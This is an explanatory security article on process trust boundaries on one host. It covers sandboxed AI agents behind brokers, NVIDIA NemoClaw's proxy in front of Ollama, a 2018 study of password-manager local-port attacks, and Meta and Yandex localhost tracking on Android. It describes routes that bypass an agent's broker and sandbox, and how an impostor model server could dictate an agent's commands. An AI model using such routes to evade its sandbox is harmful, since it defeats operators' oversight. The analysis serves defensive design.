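# Trust boundaries among processes on one host: what a sandbox for an AI agent does and does not protect

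## Processes, loopback ports and brokers on one machine

A trust boundary is a point in a computer system where a caller must show that it is entitled to what it requests. The familiar ones are between machines, as when a bank's server requires a password before it displays an account. Trust boundaries also exist, or should exist, between programs on a single computer. An ordinary laptop runs hundreds of programs at once, and some offer services to the others, such as a database, a password manager, or a model server that answers prompts using a language model stored on the laptop.

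AI agents have made trust boundaries within one machine a practical concern. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses which commands to run and which files to change. As it works, it reads web pages, code and messages, and text in any of these can divert it from its task, an attack called prompt injection. People who run agents therefore often confine them in a sandbox, a set of limits on what a process and its child processes can read, write, run or connect to. The agent then reaches services outside the sandbox through a broker, a program that decides whether to allow each request, adds a credential to it, or both.

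A broker controls the requests sent to it, but other processes can bypass it if they can reach the service behind it directly. A few operating system rules determine which processes can do so. The rules below are for Linux, and macOS handles accounts, files and local ports in much the same way.

### User accounts and files

A process is a running program. The kernel, the core of the operating system, gives every process a user ID, a number that identifies the account it runs under. According to the Linux manual page *credentials(7)*, a process that starts another passes on copies of its user and group IDs. Programs that a person launches from a terminal, and any programs those launch, therefore normally run under that person's account.

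The kernel uses these numbers when a process opens a file. Each file has an owner, a group and three sets of permission bits. According to the Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)*, the kernel applies the first set if the process's user ID equals the owner's, the second if one of the process's groups matches the file's group, and the third in every other case. The process also needs search permission on each directory in the file's path. Root, the administrator's account, bypasses these restrictions. The kernel makes these checks whichever program opens the file, so the owner doesn't have to run anything to protect it.

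The kernel checks file access by account, so a program can usually read the files of any other program run by the same user. *Your coding agent has your keys* explains that a coding agent started from a terminal can therefore read the user's SSH keys, cloud credentials and shell startup files, as can every test runner or package manager the agent launches. The agent also inherits any secrets in the shell's environment variables and passes them to the programs it launches. A line in the agent's configuration that forbids it to read a file may change what the agent attempts, but the kernel would still allow the read.

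Memory is exposed too, but how much depends on the target process and the system's settings. Debuggers use a system call, ptrace, that lets one process observe and control another and change its memory (Linux man-pages, *ptrace(2)*). Under the classic rule, a process may attach to any other process of the same user unless the target has opted out, as the key-holding program ssh-agent does. The Linux kernel documentation's *Yama* gives the example of a compromised chat program that attaches to the same user's browser or SSH session and extracts credentials. Yama is an optional security module that can restrict attachment. Setting 1 limits a process by default to attaching to its own descendants, setting 2 allows only processes with an administrator's privilege to attach, and setting 3 forbids attachment altogether. These settings don't protect files, so the user's other programs can read a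 password in a configuration file as easily as before.

### Connecting to 127.0.0.1

Programs on one machine often communicate through its network code. A server claims a port, a numbered endpoint, on some address, and other programs connect to it. Traffic to 127.0.0.1, the loopback address, never leaves the machine, so other computers cannot reach a server that listens only there unless something forwards connections to it.

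Binding a server to 127.0.0.1 keeps out other machines but not other programs on the same machine. When a process connects to port 8000 on that address, the kernel looks for a server listening on the port and, if there is one, sets up the connection without comparing the caller's user ID with the server's. The permission errors listed in the Linux man-pages' *connect(2)* are consistent with this. A connection can fail because of the file permissions on a Unix socket (a local endpoint that appears as a file), an attempt to broadcast, a firewall rule, or a policy of SELinux (an add-on system of access rules), but the page does not list a mismatch between the caller's account and the server's as a cause.

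The manual for the PostgreSQL database server warns that file-system permissions do not restrict local TCP/IP connections, which go to 127.0.0.1. The warning concerns an authentication mode called "trust", in which the server demands no proof of identity. An administrator who wants to rely on file permissions has to remove the 127.0.0.1 entry from the database's access rules or switch it to a method that authenticates callers. *LOCALHOST*, in the programming reference Valadoc, likewise states that any local user can access a socket listening on 127.0.0.1.

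Files and loopback ports have opposite access defaults. Suppose a database keeps its data in files that only its own account may read, but also listens on 127.0.0.1 in trust mode. A program running under another account cannot open the files, but it can connect to the port and get the same data from the server. The connection itself identifies the caller only by a local address and a temporary port number. To restrict access, the server's developers must build in a check, such as a secret token, or use a Unix socket. Arch Linux's *UNIX(7)* notes that connecting to a Unix socket requires write permission on it.

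On a personal laptop, an open port generally adds little for a program with full access to the user's account, since that program can read the other programs' files anyway. The port adds a lot for callers that the file check does stop, such as a program under a different account, or a sandboxed program that may read only one directory but shares the host's network. For them, the port may be the only way in.

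### Containers, host networking and virtual machines

A Linux network namespace gives a group of processes their own network devices, routing tables, firewall rules and port numbers, according to the *network_namespaces(7)* man page. Each namespace has its own loopback interface, so port 8000 on 127.0.0.1 in one namespace is unrelated to port 8000 on 127.0.0.1 in another. Traffic crosses between two namespaces only over a link that someone sets up, such as a pair of virtual network devices with one end in each.

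A container is a group of processes that share the host's kernel but have their own view of files, processes and usually the network. If the container has its own network namespace, a program inside it that connects to 127.0.0.1 reaches only programs in that namespace, so it cannot reach the host's loopback services.

The host networking option undoes this by starting the container in the host's own network namespace. The container keeps its separate files and process list, but 127.0.0.1 now refers to the host's loopback, and every service there that doesn't check its callers is open to code in the container. People choose the option to avoid setting up links and forwarded ports. The difference is easy to miss because the result still looks like a container from the outside.

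A virtual machine isolates programs at a lower level than a standard container does, because it runs its own kernel on simulated hardware. A program in a standard container makes system calls to the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let the program escape. Accounts, files and the loopback interface inside a virtual machine belong to the guest system, and user ID 1000 in the guest has no permissions on the host.

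Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, compares these options in its deployment guide and cautions that virtual machines are not automatically more secure. Their security depends on the hypervisor, the program that runs them, and on the code that imitates hardware devices. A middle option, gVisor, intercepts a container's system calls before they reach the host kernel. Virtual machines are also lighter than they once were. Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines called microVMs, can boot one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of memory overhead. In the arrangement Anthropic describes, each microVM holds one agent and has no external network interface, and the agent's traffic leaves through a dedicated channel to a broker on the host.

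### Brokers and the reference monitor

A broker lets the agent use a credential without holding it. The agent sends a request without the key, and the broker, which runs outside the sandbox, adds the key and forwards the request. The broker can also refuse destinations that are not on a list, and keep a log.

A broker controls access to a service only if every route to the service passes through the broker. Operators often direct an agent's traffic to a broker by setting an environment variable such as HTTP_PROXY, but programs can ignore the variable. According to Anthropic, the fetch function of Node.js, a widely used JavaScript runtime, ignores it by default. The operator can enforce use of the broker by giving the container no outside network and mounting the broker's Unix socket into it, so that direct connections to other hosts fail. This controls every route out of the sandbox, but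 nothing done to the container affects routes to the service from elsewhere on the host.

The problem of protecting a computer from its own users is more than fifty years old. In 1972 the US Air Force commissioned a study of how people with different security clearances could share computers. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) treats a malicious user with legitimate access who can write and run programs as the main threat. A barrier around the whole machine does not stop this attacker, who already has an account.

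The study proposed the reference monitor, a design in which the system checks every reference by a program to any other program, data or device against a list of what the user or program may do. The mechanism that does the checking must be tamperproof, always be invoked, and be small enough to analyze and test completely. Anderson concluded from the second requirement that any programs that run without the check are part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard. On a laptop with an unguarded port behind a broker, that would include every program able to connect to the port, such as a music player.

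Two examples in the study show what the requirement rules out and what it permits. The first is a Honeywell mainframe whose hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. This check was sound, but programs could get around it because they read and wrote data by calling the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran with the check suspended. The supervisor could not qualify as the checking mechanism either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large for anyone to test completely.

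The other example is close to a modern broker. Anderson thought that even the machines of 1972 could support a secure system for querying a database, as long as the mechanism checked every reference to the data and the users had no other facilities and could not do general programming. The people who built and maintained the system also had to be trustworthy, since any of them could plant a trap door. A developer's laptop fails the condition about users because it is meant for general programming.

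*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) turned the second requirement into a design principle called complete mediation, under which the system must check every access to every object for authority. This requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, which a bare loopback connection lacks. The paper also describes the structure that a broker and its service should form, a protected subsystem. Only the subsystem's own programs can touch its data, and all other callers must use designated entry points. A second, unguarded port on the service is an entry point that nobody designated. The paper treats a violation of its principles as a symptom of possible trouble and a reason to review the design, rather than as a breach of an absolute rule. The review may find that the open port gives out nothing of value.

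### The protected path and process isolation

In this example, one host runs four programs. The first is an agent in a container that has its own network namespace and no outside network access. The second is a broker that runs on the host. Its Unix socket is mounted into the container and is the agent's only connection to anything outside the container. The third is a service that listens on port 8000 of the host's loopback interface and does not check who connects to it. The fourth, the updater of a note-taking app, is unrelated to the other three.

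The broker forwards the agent's request to read a record but refuses its request to delete the record. If the agent tries to connect to port 8000 directly, the connection fails because nothing listens on that port in the container's own loopback. The protected path runs from the sandboxed agent to the service through the broker, which applies its checks.

The updater, perhaps after an attacker has tampered with it, then connects to port 8000 and sends the same deletion request. The kernel delivers it and the service deletes the record. The broker is working correctly, but this request bypassed it, so its log contains only the one deletion it refused.

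This host lacks process isolation, the property that one process cannot read, control or impersonate another, or use its services, without permission. Process isolation is weaker than what Saltzer and Schroeder call complete isolation, where no information or control passes between compartments. Complete isolation would not work here because the agent and the service have to exchange something. If the service stops, the updater can also impersonate it by claiming port 8000. A broker that doesn't verify which process is listening there will then send the updater the agent's requests, along with any credential the broker adds to them.

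Even if the agent runs in a stronger sandbox, such as a microVM, the updater can still reach the service in one step. Moving the service to its own user account protects its files and memory, because the updater, as an ordinary program under another account, can no longer read the service's private data or attach to its process. The updater can still connect to the port, however. Requiring a token at the port blocks callers that don't have it, but if the service still runs under the user's account and keeps the token in an ordinary file there, the updater can read the file and present the token. Protecting the service on this host therefore requires both a separate account and a check at the port, and the broker's copy of the token must also be out of the updater's reach.

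## A local model server behind a broker: NVIDIA NemoClaw and Ollama

Ollama is a program that downloads language models and runs them on the user's computer. Other programs send it prompts over HTTP, the protocol of the web, usually on port 11434. Ollama has no built-in authentication, so it answers any program that can connect to the port, like the unguarded service in the example of the four programs.

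NVIDIA's NemoClaw puts a broker in front of Ollama. Ollama's *NemoClaw* describes the software as an open source security stack for OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own machines. NemoClaw sets up the agent, connects it to a model and confines it with a second NVIDIA program, OpenShell. The model can be a commercial service or a local one on Ollama. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* recommends the local option for sensitive work because the data stays on the machine. NemoClaw changes quickly, and at version 0.0.138 NVIDIA's *Release Notes* still describe it as being in an early preview that began in March 2026.

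On Linux and macOS, OpenShell checks the agent's requests to Ollama as they leave the sandbox, and a small proxy that NVIDIA placed in front of Ollama in April 2026 also checks them. A program that runs directly on the host can skip both checks.

### OpenShell's checks inside the sandbox

An OpenShell installation has a gateway and one or more sandboxes. NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes the gateway as the control plane, which holds the settings and delivers policies to the sandboxes. Inside each sandbox, a program called the supervisor launches the agent and acts as the local security boundary. NVIDIA lists protections including limits on file access and system calls, a separate network namespace, and a proxy for outgoing connections.

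According to NemoClaw's security overview, OpenShell enforces network rules at the gateway. NVIDIA's material on OpenShell is more specific. It describes a proxy inside the sandbox that intercepts every outgoing connection and checks the destination, port and calling program against the policy that the gateway supplies.

By default, OpenShell blocks any connection the agent attempts unless a policy entry lists the destination. When it blocks an attempt, it prompts the operator, who can approve the destination. An approval lasts until someone destroys and recreates the sandbox, so one careless approval of a broad domain can leave a route open for a long time.

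OpenShell also blocks loopback and link-local addresses outright. The link-local range includes the services from which cloud machines fetch their credentials. The sandbox has its own loopback, so the agent cannot reach the host's loopback directly. But a proxy opens connections on behalf of its clients. If a proxy with access to the host's network accepts a request for 127.0.0.1:11434, it connects to the host's loopback for the agent. The loopback block prevents this attack, known as server-side request forgery, whatever network the proxy runs in.

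A policy entry can also restrict which programs may use a destination. According to NVIDIA, OpenShell identifies the caller by reading /proc/<pid>/exe, the kernel's record of which file a process is running. It uses this record because a process cannot choose it, unlike the name the process displays. OpenShell also reads this record for the programs that launched the caller, and computes a SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint of the contents, for each file on first use. If someone swaps a file while the sandbox is running, its hash changes and OpenShell denies the request. The GitHub preset, for example, lets only /usr/bin/git reach github.com, so a Python script that the agent writes to upload a file there cannot connect.

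These rules identify a program but not what it is being used for, so an agent that may run git can use it to push data to GitHub. For some destinations, OpenShell can also inspect the method and path of each HTTP request, which lets an operator allow reading but not deletion. Without that inspection, the proxy passes on whatever the permitted program sends.

Processes inside the sandbox are also poorly separated. The agent shares a user account with its supervisor and gateway processes, so it can send them signals or imitate them, which NVIDIA lists as a known limitation. Health checks show that a service is responding, but not which process is responding. NVIDIA advises operators who need separate accounts for the agent and its gateway to deploy the software outside OpenShell, which means giving up OpenShell's containment.

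None of these checks applies to a program outside the sandbox. If someone starts the same agent software from an ordinary terminal, Ollama treats it like any other program on the host. NVIDIA similarly warns that neither the network policy nor the authentication for model requests applies to an agent launched outside the managed path.

### One request from the agent to the model

When the agent asks the local model to summarize a file it has read, the route the request takes depends on the age of the installation. According to NVIDIA's *About Inference Routing*, each new sandbox that uses Ollama gets its own connection, which NVIDIA calls a sandbox-attached provider, to the model server. Older sandboxes keep a shared route through an internal address, inference.local. In both cases, the real credential stays outside the sandbox.

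With an attached provider, the agent's configuration contains a placeholder instead of the credential. OpenShell checks the destination and the calling program, then replaces the placeholder with the real token. On the older route, according to NVIDIA, a component called the privacy router discards any credential the caller supplied, adds the correct one and applies the configured model. NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox routes all inference to a local GPU backend* (2026) places this interception before the request leaves the sandbox's network namespace. An agent tricked into printing all its secrets therefore cannot reveal the real token.

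The request then crosses the Docker bridge, a virtual network that links containers to the host. Inside the sandbox, the host's name is host.openshell.internal, which resolves to a private network address, not loopback. The sandbox can't connect to the host's loopback, so some program has to listen for its requests on another address.

That program is NemoClaw's authentication proxy, on port 11435. It compares the token in the request with its own copy. If they match, it removes the token and forwards the request to Ollama at 127.0.0.1:11434, and the answer comes back the same way. If they don't match, the proxy returns HTTP error 401, "unauthorized".

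By the time the request reaches Ollama, it carries no proof of where it came from, and any program on the host can send one like it.

### The change of April 2026

Before NemoClaw added the authentication proxy, its setup instructions were to make Ollama listen on 0.0.0.0:11434, which means port 11434 on every network address the machine has, because the sandbox couldn't reach Ollama on loopback. The sandbox could then connect without a password, but so could every other container and every machine on the local network.

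On 15 April 2026 an NVIDIA developer opened pull request 1922, a proposed change to NemoClaw's code titled *fix(security): add authenticated reverse proxy for local Ollama* (prekshivyas, 2026). The pull request classified the open port under CWE-668, the category for resources that the wrong parties can reach in a public catalogue of software weaknesses. It moved Ollama back to 127.0.0.1:11434 and put the proxy on 0.0.0.0:11435. Containers would still have an address to connect to, but the program listening there would check credentials.

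The credential is a bearer token, a secret string that grants access to whoever presents it. NemoClaw generates it from 24 random bytes, which gives about 6 × 10^57 possible values, too many to guess. The proxy also takes the same time to compare tokens whether or not they match. An ordinary comparison can stop at the first wrong character, so an attacker might work out the token piece by piece by measuring response times.

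NemoClaw keeps the token in a file in the user's home directory, with permissions that let only the owner read or write it. The first version of the code kept the token only in memory, and CodeRabbit, an automated review tool, flagged that a setup resumed after an interruption would have lost it. When a program writes a file, Node.js, the JavaScript runtime the proxy uses, applies the requested permissions only if the file is new. An existing file with looser permissions would have kept them, so the developer added a step that resets the permissions after every write.

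The review also found that the code could mistake other local processes for the proxy. To clear away old copies of the proxy, the original code killed whatever process was using port 11435, even an unrelated program. The revised code first looks for the proxy's name in the process's command line. The test for a running proxy originally accepted any program that answered a simple request on the port. The developer changed it to send the token and check whether the listener accepts it, but a fake server that accepts every token could also pass.

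The pull request came with seven end-to-end tests, which used a mock server in place of Ollama. The cases it lists are requests to the proxy with no token, the wrong token and the right token, and requests to a path that needed no token. They test whether the proxy accepts and rejects requests correctly, but not whether a caller on the host can bypass it.

NVIDIA adopted the design. The proposal had a label for release 0.0.18, and NVIDIA's *Use a Local Inference Server* for that version describes the same proxy, ports and token file as part of the product. The current instructions, *Set Up Ollama*, keep this arrangement except on Windows machines running Linux through the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL).

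The installer also has to make sure that Ollama's old port, 11434, isn't open to the network. If it finds Ollama listening on a network address, it restarts Ollama on loopback. An unattended installation on Linux may lack the administrator rights to do this for an existing Ollama service. In that case, NemoClaw checks every listener on the port and stops if any accepts connections from outside the machine, or if it can't tell whether one does.

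### The model list and Windows

The April design made two exceptions. One was GET /api/tags, a request for the list of installed models, which the proxy forwarded without requiring a token so that container health checks would keep working. Anyone on the local network could still see which models a machine had, but not run them. The leak was small, but an attacker could have used it to learn that the machine had a model server and what it was capable of.

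NVIDIA closed this exception in version 0.0.40, in May 2026. The *Release Notes* for that version state that every native Ollama route through the proxy, including the model list, requires the token. Health checks don't need the exception, because the current check on the host treats any HTTP response, even a 401 refusal, as a sign that the proxy is running.

The other exception, for WSL, has lasted longer. The April code skipped the proxy on WSL2 because Docker could reach the model server directly there. Several releases later, according to NVIDIA's *Use a Local Inference Server* for version 0.0.35, NemoClaw still set Ollama on the Windows side to listen on 0.0.0.0:11434, with no proxy in front of it. This left users of that setup with the kind of exposure that the pull request had removed elsewhere.

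NemoClaw now sets Ollama on Windows to listen only on 127.0.0.1, and Docker Desktop, which runs the containers, carries the sandbox's requests to it. NVIDIA relies on Ollama's check of the HTTP Host header, which names the server a client wants, and still uses no proxy or token. Before accepting this setup, NemoClaw sends Ollama a request with an untrusted name and requires Ollama to refuse it with error 403.

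The Host check helps against web pages, because the browser sets the Host header and a page can't put a trusted name there. Other programs can put any name in the header, so a Windows program can use the model server freely. Another container under Docker Desktop probably can too, since the route that carries the sandbox's requests doesn't depend on a secret.

### Who can reach the model

The table below covers the current design on Linux or macOS, with Ollama listening on loopback and the proxy running. Its results follow from NVIDIA's description of the design and the operating system rules in the previous section, not from tests on a running machine. "Another container" means one with its own network namespace.

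| Caller | Route | Check it meets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed agent, by the configured route | OpenShell's proxy, then port 11435 on the host | OpenShell's policy, then the token, which OpenShell adds | Can use the model |
| Sandboxed agent, trying Ollama directly | 127.0.0.1:11434 | OpenShell's block on loopback | No connection |
| Another container | Port 11435 on the host's bridge address | Token | Error 401 without the token |
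| Host program of the same user | 127.0.0.1:11434 | None | Can use all of Ollama's API |
| Host program of another user | 127.0.0.1:11434 | None | Can use all of Ollama's API |
| Machine on the local network | Port 11435 on the host's network address | Token, and the host's firewall if it has one | Error 401 without the token, or no connection |

Before April 2026, the other container and the machine on the local network could use Ollama as freely as the host programs can. The change blocked both of them, but the host programs still have access, as does any container that uses host networking.

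The file permissions on the token don't help against host programs. A program run by the same user can read the token file and one under another account can't, but neither needs the token, because only port 11435 requires it.

NemoClaw's own tools connect to Ollama directly. The setup wizard requests Ollama's version on port 11434. Since version 0.0.42, the status command has tested the proxy and the server at 127.0.0.1:11434 separately to show which one has failed. Other host programs can connect the same way.

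In the documentation for version 0.0.18, NVIDIA wrote that Ollama "is never exposed without authentication". This is true for other machines and ordinary containers, but not for programs on the host. NVIDIA's more careful claim on the same page, that containers and other hosts on the local network reach Ollama only through the proxy, matches the design.

### What a caller gains at port 11434

The most obvious gain is free use of the model. Any host program can send prompts to Ollama, which runs them on the user's graphics processor (GPU). Ollama charges nothing per request, so this use would not appear on a bill, nor would it appear in OpenShell's logs, because the traffic never enters a sandbox. The user might notice only a slower machine.

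A caller can also manage the server's models. In the Windows setup, NemoClaw downloads missing models through Ollama's HTTP API, and other programs can do the same until the disk is full. NemoClaw unloads a model from GPU memory by sending a request that sets `keep_alive` to zero. Another program could keep sending this request and force Ollama to reload the agent's model repeatedly. Unloading leaves the downloaded files in place, but Ollama's API also has a call that deletes them, and the agent would then have no model until someone downloaded it again.

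The harm from these calls is mostly lost computing time and an agent that stops working. The caller doesn't get the agent's files or the credentials for its other services. The same layout would expose much more around a password manager or a company database than it does around a model server.

The open port also matters more on a machine that several people share, because it lets one person's programs use, unload or delete the models that another person's agent depends on. On a laptop with one user, the port mostly saves a hostile program some effort, since a program with access to the GPU could run its own model.

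The system-wide installation on Linux gives Ollama its own account, but the port stays open. Ollama carries out requests with its own permissions, so someone who couldn't delete a model file directly could ask Ollama to delete it.

### The network, and a server that checks for itself

The proxy greatly improves protection against attacks from the local network. Previously, anyone on the same office or café network who found the port could use or delete the models on a developer's machine, but now they also need a secret that they can't guess.

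The proxy still listens on every network address, although only the containers need it, so a stolen token would work from another machine on the network unless a firewall blocked the port. The token would probably keep working for a while, since NemoClaw reuses it after a reboot and for every gateway on the host. When containers can't reach the proxy, NemoClaw suggests a firewall rule that opens port 11435 only to the sandboxes' Docker network. On a machine that otherwise blocks incoming connections, the rest of the local network remains blocked.

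The token also doesn't limit what its holder can do. The proxy forwards any request with a valid token, whether it is for a summary or a new model. Any finer limit on the agent has to come from OpenShell's rules about request paths.

NemoClaw handles another model server, vLLM, more strictly than Ollama. NVIDIA's *Choose a Local Inference Server* describes a fixed vLLM setup for the company's DGX Spark desktop computer in which the server itself requires a key, on loopback as well as on the Docker network. NemoClaw exposes the server at only two addresses, 127.0.0.1 and the host's private address on the Docker bridge, and never on 0.0.0.0, so machines on the local network have no port to connect to.

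Unlike Ollama, vLLM requires a key from programs on the host that connect to it directly. NemoClaw stores the key in a file that only its owner can open. A program under another account can connect to vLLM's port but can't read the key, so the server refuses its requests.

This protection applies only if NemoClaw set up the server. Users can also connect a model server that they already run, which may not require a key. For such servers, the instructions for version 0.0.18 told users to type any text into the key field, and suggested "dummy". Even with a real key, a program running as the same user can open the key file and use vLLM just as the agent does.

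## Studies of programs that talk over local ports: password managers and Android apps

Unguarded local connections were a known problem years before people ran AI agents on laptops. In *Man-in-the-Machine*, Bui, Rao and colleagues (2018) described 13 products, six of them password managers, whose internal connections another user of the same computer could abuse. They knew of little earlier research on this threat to password managers, so theirs is probably the first systematic evidence of it. In 2025, other researchers disclosed that Meta and the Russian company Yandex had used loopback ports on Android phones to link people's web browsing to the companies' apps.

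### Another user on the same computer

Many desktop programs run as several processes that exchange data. A password manager, for example, often has an app that stores the encrypted passwords and a browser extension that fills them in on web pages. Bui and colleagues studied the connections between such parts.

Their attacker is a coworker, relative or guest with an ordinary account on the victim's computer. File permissions keep the attacker out of the victim's files, so the attack has to go through the connection. The attacker only needs a process that keeps running while the victim works. This is easy to arrange because switching users leaves the first user's programs running in the background, and some machines accept remote logins. In many offices, employees can log in to each other's workstations.

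The researchers examined three kinds of channel:

- **Network sockets on loopback.** Besides connecting to a listening port, any process can claim a free one numbered 1024 or higher. The operating system does stop outsiders from listening in on an existing connection, so an attacker has to be at one end of it.
- **Windows named pipes.** Programs find these channels by name, in a directory open to every user. A pipe has an access list, but whichever process creates the pipe first writes the list.
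- **USB devices.** Windows let one user's background processes reach a security key that another user had plugged in. Linux gave access only to the user at the screen.

Some channels, such as anonymous pipes, were immune. One process creates both ends of the pipe and passes one to a program it starts, so there is no name or port number for an outsider to claim. Only related processes can use such a pipe, however, and an app and a browser usually start separately.

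Bui and colleagues chose password managers as their main case because the data is obviously secret, so a violation is easy to recognize. They also studied hardware login devices, a database, a messaging app and programs that control a background service over HTTP. They worked out how the parts of each product communicated, partly by reading the code of browser extensions, and carried out the attacks on macOS High Sierra, Windows 7 and Windows 8.1.

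| Product | Channel | Attacker's role | What the attacker could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboForm | Loopback port | Client | Read everything in the password vault |
| Dashlane | Loopback port | Server | Read visited pages and typed passwords |
| 1Password | Loopback port | Server | Read page addresses and data typed into forms |
| F-Secure Key | Loopback port | Client and server | Cause passwords to go to the wrong websites |
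| Sticky Password | Loopback port | Client and server | Read every stored password |
| Password Boss | Named pipe | Between the two | Read passwords in transit |
| FIDO U2F security key | USB | Direct access | Pass the second login check, given the password |
| DigiSign card reader | Loopback port | Client | Have the victim's smart card sign other data |
| Blizzard's game updater | Loopback port | Client | Give the updater commands |
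| Transmission | Loopback port | Client | Control file downloads |
| Spotify | Loopback port | Client | Play songs |
| MySQL on Windows | Named pipe | Between the two | Read and change database queries |
| Keybase on Windows | Named pipe | Server | Gain access to the victim's messaging account |

The study lists the products that failed but not the total number tested, so it gives no failure rate. Not every program had the flaws. Cloud storage programs such as Dropbox, SpiderOak and Box generally had better safeguards, and the well-designed programs checked which user and which program file were at the other end of the connection.

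### Client, server and go-between

The simplest attack is to pose as the client. RoboForm's app answered requests on a loopback port without authentication, so another user's process could request the list of stored items and then each item, including passwords. Ollama's port also lacks authentication.

Blizzard and Transmission had recently fixed a vulnerability that let web pages send commands to their services. They did this by checking the Host header, as NemoClaw's Windows setup does, but the researchers' client for Blizzard's updater bypassed the check by sending a false header.

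An attacker can pose as the server by claiming the port before the real program starts. The client then connects to the usual port and reaches the attacker's process. Dashlane's app switched to another port without notifying the user when its own was taken, and F-Secure Key failed to start.

Sticky Password exposed an access key this way. Its browser extension got the key from the app over a safe channel, then sent it to whichever process held the app's loopback port, without checking the recipient. The key was a bearer token, so an impostor on that port could later present it to the real app and read all the passwords.

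The third attack combines the other two. The attacker poses as the server to the client and as the client to the server, then passes messages along while reading or changing them. This is hard to do with ports, since the attacker and the real server can't both listen on the same one. Some programs made it easier by moving to a predictable second port. With Windows named pipes, the attacker and the server can use the same name, because a pipe can have several instances. The full attack worked on two products, Password Boss and MySQL, and both used named pipes.

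With Password Boss, the browser started a small helper program and communicated with it over a protected channel, but the helper then passed the messages unencrypted to the main app through a pipe that any logged-in user could open. NemoClaw similarly protects only part of its route to Ollama, with checks between the agent and the proxy but none between the proxy and the model server.

The security key failed because it couldn't display what it was approving. The user touches a button to confirm a login, and the key signs the first request that arrives after the touch. In the researchers' tests, a background program that sent requests faster than the browser got the attacker's login signed every time, using a touch the user had meant for their own.

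### The check that failed in 1Password

The 1Password app had much stronger defenses than RoboForm. The vulnerable version, 6.8.4 on macOS with the Safari extension, ran a server on a loopback port. When a program first connected, the app checked that it was a known browser, using the code signature that identifies its publisher, and that it belonged to the same user. These checks blocked most attempts to impersonate the extension.

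The app and the extension then paired. Both displayed a six-digit code, and the user confirmed in the app that the codes matched. After that, the app and extension agreed on a key to encrypt their later messages.

All of this protected the app from a false extension. The extension had no such protection, because the user's confirmation went only to the app and the extension relied on the app to report it. A false app could skip the confirmation and report success. Encryption didn't help, because the extension had agreed on the key with the impostor. The extension then followed the impostor's commands, including one to collect the current page's address and whatever the user had entered into the page's forms.

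Dashlane made the same mistake. Its app verified the browser's signature and owner, but its extension didn't verify the app. The extension couldn't make the same check because browser extensions can't call the operating system functions that reveal which process holds the other end of a connection. A broker on the host is an ordinary desktop program, so it can call them.

The researchers reported the flaws to the vendors and wrote that they believed the vendors had taken steps, but didn't list any fixes. They also assessed a planned revision of the interface that DigiSign used. The revision required encryption and allowed only one port, which would have stopped the attack they had demonstrated, but the card reader still wouldn't have authenticated its callers. The results apply to 2018 versions and are weak evidence of how secure these products are today.

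### A broker that trusts a port number

Bui and colleagues didn't test AI agents, so applying their findings to brokers is an inference. Like the updater in the example of the four programs, an impostor could take over Ollama's port if Ollama stops, perhaps for an update or after a crash. Unless NemoClaw's proxy checks which process is listening, it will send the agent's prompts to the impostor and accept the impostor's replies.

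Those prompts can contain source code, private documents and anything else the agent has read, and an impostor with internet access could send them anywhere. The agent's sandbox wouldn't prevent this, because the impostor runs outside it.

The replies may be the bigger problem. An agent acts on what its model returns, so an impostor can choose the agent's next command directly, whereas an instruction hidden in a web page works only if the model follows it. The sandbox still limits the agent to the files and destinations that its policy allows, but the impostor controls what the agent does within those limits.

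Requiring a key at the model server doesn't fix this, because the server also has to prove its identity to the broker. NemoClaw's proxy removes its token before it forwards a request, so a false Ollama wouldn't receive the token. In the stricter vLLM setup, however, callers must send the server a key. An impostor holding vLLM's port would receive that key and could use it on the real server later, as with Sticky Password.

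### Android apps that listened for web pages

Android separates programs more strictly than a desktop does. Each app runs under its own Linux user ID, so the kernel keeps it out of other apps' files and memory. Browsers also confine web pages. But all apps could use the same loopback addresses, and Girish, Acar and colleagues (2025), in *Covert Web-to-App Tracking via Localhost on Android*, pointed out that an app could listen on those addresses without asking the user for permission.

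*Bridges to Self* (Vlummens, Girish and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how Meta and Yandex used this gap. Both companies make popular Android apps and supply scripts that website owners add to their pages to measure visits and advertising. A company's script in the browser could therefore communicate with its app on the same phone through a loopback port.

Meta's script, the Meta Pixel, gives each browser an identifier and stores it in a cookie for the site being visited. On Android, the script also sent the identifier to loopback ports where the Facebook or Instagram app was listening. The app forwarded it to Meta's servers, which let Meta link the visit to the person's account. When Yandex's script contacted a Yandex app over loopback, the app replied with identifiers for the phone, including Android's advertising ID, and the script passed the reply to Yandex.

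Private browsing and deleting cookies didn't help, because they change what a browser stores and the app still knew who the user was. A virtual private network didn't block the exchange either. Using their own test apps, the researchers showed that loopback connections also crossed between Android's work and personal profiles, which employers use to keep company data separate.

Vlummens and colleagues loaded the 100,000 most popular websites in a crawler that imitated an Android phone, and ran 5,000 popular apps on modified phones that recorded which ports the apps opened. In April 2025, 17,368 sites contacted loopback through WebRTC, a browser technology for calls and direct data transfer, when the crawler visited from the United States, and 15,819 did when it visited from the European Union. Meta accounted for about 99% of these sites. About 1,300 others contacted loopback through ordinary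 web requests, about 95% of them because of Yandex. These counts are lower bounds because the crawler opened only each site's front page.

The researchers then revisited the affected sites without accepting any cookie notice. Meta's script still made the connection on more than three quarters of the sites that carried it, and Yandex's script did so on more than four fifths.

According to archived web pages, Yandex had done this since February 2017 and Meta since September 2024. Neither was easy to detect. Yandex's apps waited about three days before opening their ports, while most automated app tests finish within hours. Meta switched from ordinary web requests to WebRTC, which doesn't appear in the network panel of Chrome's developer tools. In 2024, website owners asked on Meta's forum why their pages were contacting the visitor's own device, but Meta didn't answer.

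The companies' use of local ports also exposed users' browsing to other apps. Yandex's script and the first version of Meta's sent unencrypted web requests that named the site the person was visiting. Any other app that listened on one of the expected ports could collect this information, and the researchers built an app that did. This is the same kind of attack as the server impersonation of 2018, but between apps with separate user IDs.

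### What the companies and browser makers changed

The researchers told Google in March 2025 and went public on 3 June. Both companies stopped that day. Meta described its decision as a pause. In a statement published by Android Authority (2025), apparently from Yandex, the company said it was removing the feature from its apps and was in contact with Google about the app store's rules. Google was investigating, according to Schneier on Security's *New Way to Covertly Track Android Users* (2025). When Vlummens and colleagues repeated the Android crawl later in June, WebRTC connections to loopback had fallen by more than 97%.

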